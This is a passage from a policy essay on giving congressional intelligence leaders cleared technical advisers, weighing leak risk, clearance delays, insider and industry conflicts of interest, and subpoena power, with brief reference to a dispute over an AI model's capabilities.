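Patel and Deeks both favor an expert board within the executive branch, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Such a board might get better access than an office of Congress, because it would belong to the same branch as the agencies. But long vacancies could disable it, as once happened to the privacy board.

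Some checks on AI claims need very little access. In June 2026 an engineer working for a committee could have tested Anthropic's main defense of Fable by checking whether weaker models found the same flaws. This would have required only a copy of Amazon's prompts and ordinary accounts at other AI companies. Members would probably have had an answer within a day or two, without relying on Anthropic or the Commerce Department. Testing Fable itself would have been much harder while it was offline, so a committee that expects to need a model in an emergency should arrange access beforehand with both the company and the government.

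### Leaks and delay

Clark's history of congressional disclosures suggests that members are a greater danger than staff, though officials will object that every adviser is one more person who might talk. Members also have less to fear from disclosing secrets. When Representative Darrell Issa reportedly put details of a secret wiretap application into the Congressional Record, the Constitution protected him from prosecution, as Clark explains in Washington University in St. Louis' *Issa latest example in long history of using Congressional Record*. An adviser who gave the same details to a reporter would not have that protection, and would lose their clearance and probably their career.

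The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks about whether cleared advisers would leak, because members have kept their staff out of the most sensitive briefings, so staff had no chance to leak what was said there. The added risk also depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a year. If 100 people know, the chance of a leak is about 9.5 percent, and adding eight technologists, one for each of the eight members briefed, raises it to 10.2 percent. If only 12 people know, adding the same eight raises it from 1.2 percent to 2.0 percent, an increase of about two-thirds. For secrets known to very few people, the eight members could share one adviser.

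American courts already accept some risk of this kind. In criminal cases involving classified evidence, defense lawyers with clearances can see the evidence and argue against the government. *Oversight of National Security Secrecy in the United States* describes this as a stronger check than the British system of special advocates, in which McGahey had worked. It would be strange to deny similar access to an engineer advising a senator.

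Delay is a bigger problem for some designs than others. A panel that needs three months cannot help with a raid planned for Saturday. But much of the delay comes from getting advisers cleared before they can begin work. In Britain a new clearance would have taken longer than the entire review, so a committee that waits until the White House calls to look for an engineer has started too late. If advisers are already cleared, even an hour can be useful, because an engineer can usually tell quickly whether anyone has run the test on which a claim depends.

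A review also takes people away from other work. The British agencies had spent 2,270 hours by early July, more than a year's work for one person, and some of the staff involved would otherwise have been tracking terrorists. That much time is reasonable for examining four permanent powers but would be too much for every cyber operation. A committee would therefore have to choose a few claims to test thoroughly.

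### Former insiders and people from industry

Engineers who understand secret systems have usually worked on them. *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that former intelligence employees make up a disproportionate share of the oversight committees' professional staff, and that it was hard to think of anyone on the staff who had come from a career in civil liberties. The former employees know the subject and already have clearances, but they may share the agencies' outlook, and some may hope to go back.

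Anderson made the opposite point about Nowill, whose knowledge of GCHQ's secret systems he called "a rare commodity". He thought the team could not have challenged the agency on technical matters without it. Both views are plausible. In the invented example of the power stations, suppose a former agency engineer recognizes nearly every true claim but is too trusting, while an engineer new to the field is skeptical but misses evidence that an insider would understand.

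| Adviser | True claims confirmed | False claims confirmed | Chance the claim is true if confirmed | Chance it is true if not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former agency engineer | 90% | 40% | 71% | 15% |
| Engineer new to the field | 60% | 20% | 76% | 35% |

The insider's "no" is much stronger evidence than the newcomer's, since it leaves only a 15 percent chance that the claim is true, while the newcomer's "yes" is only slightly stronger than the insider's. A member should therefore take a former NSA engineer's doubts about the NSA very seriously. With two advisers, it would make sense to pick one of each, as Anderson did when he put a GCHQ veteran and a lawyer for suspects on the same team.

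Ties to AI companies create a similar problem, with more money involved. Many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for or own shares in the companies that build them. In the dispute over Fable, an adviser with Anthropic shares would have had a reason to call the jailbreak trivial, and one from a competitor to call it serious. The Clipper review included an engineer whose employer was about to sell the product. Legislators can't simply rely on the companies either. Patel quotes Deeks's warning that companies "could be careless or untruthful about the training data they use", and adds that they are pressing the government to adopt more AI.

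A committee can ask advisers to disclose their investments, and can keep them from reviewing claims about their own employers or close competitors. It can also ask for a test that someone else could repeat, like Anthropic's, which gave the same task to eight other models. The advisers' interests matter much less once another engineer can run the same prompts and check whether the answers match.

Party loyalty may be harder to deal with. POGO observes that committee staff largely reflect the interests of the chair or ranking member who chose them. If each of the eight leaders brings a personal technologist, the experts may split four to four along party lines. A panel that both parties must approve would probably be more cautious, but its findings would be harder to dismiss.

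### Advice without a veto

None of these designs lets a legislator stop a secret action. Representative Nancy Pelosi wrote in 2006, as Block quotes her, that when the administration notifies a few leaders, "it is not seeking approval". Vicki Divoll, a former general counsel of the Senate committee, argued that the four leaders who heard about the interrogation program could have shouted at the briefers or written harsh letters without any effect. An adviser would have improved the letters but given the leaders no power to stop the program.

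Congress has tried to require by law that more of its members be told about covert actions. A bill for fiscal year 2007 would have required the president to tell both full committees about every covert action, or at least tell them when he was withholding information, and would have made intelligence funding conditional on notification. The Bush administration threatened a veto, arguing that an all-or-nothing rule would discourage officials from sharing their most sensitive information. Clark found that the Obama administration also opposed telling the full committees about covert actions.

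To avoid the veto, Block proposes that the House and Senate use their own rules to turn the Gang of Eight into a permanent joint committee that could issue subpoenas and sue the executive branch. A chair from one chamber and a vice-chair from the other would both have to agree. The Senate's minority could still stop the plan, because ending debate on a change to the Senate's rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting.

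Subpoenas would greatly help a technical adviser, because a committee could use them to obtain the logs and test reports that officials leave out of a briefing. The threat of a subpoena can be effective even on secret matters. In September 2019, the chairman of the House intelligence committee publicly subpoenaed the acting director of national intelligence over a withheld whistleblower complaint, and within weeks the House began an impeachment inquiry.

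But Block designed his committee mainly for programs that the president unlawfully hides from the intelligence committees. It would help less with a covert action that he has properly reported to the Gang of Eight, because he would have broken no rule. A lawsuit would also take far longer than most operations. And if the president's party controlled both chambers, the two leaders who could issue a subpoena would be the least likely to do so.

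The Technical Advisory Group had more influence than most advisers because its findings went to a committee that was about to write a budget. Cleared advisers could influence a covert action in the same way, though more slowly. When officials first brief the eight, an adviser could write a short assessment listing what the officials claimed and what they had not tested, and leave it in the committee's secure rooms. When the CIA's contingency reserve next needed refilling, the leaders could ask for the missing tests and compare the claims with what had happened. They could also tell colleagues that they would not support more money until they had an answer.
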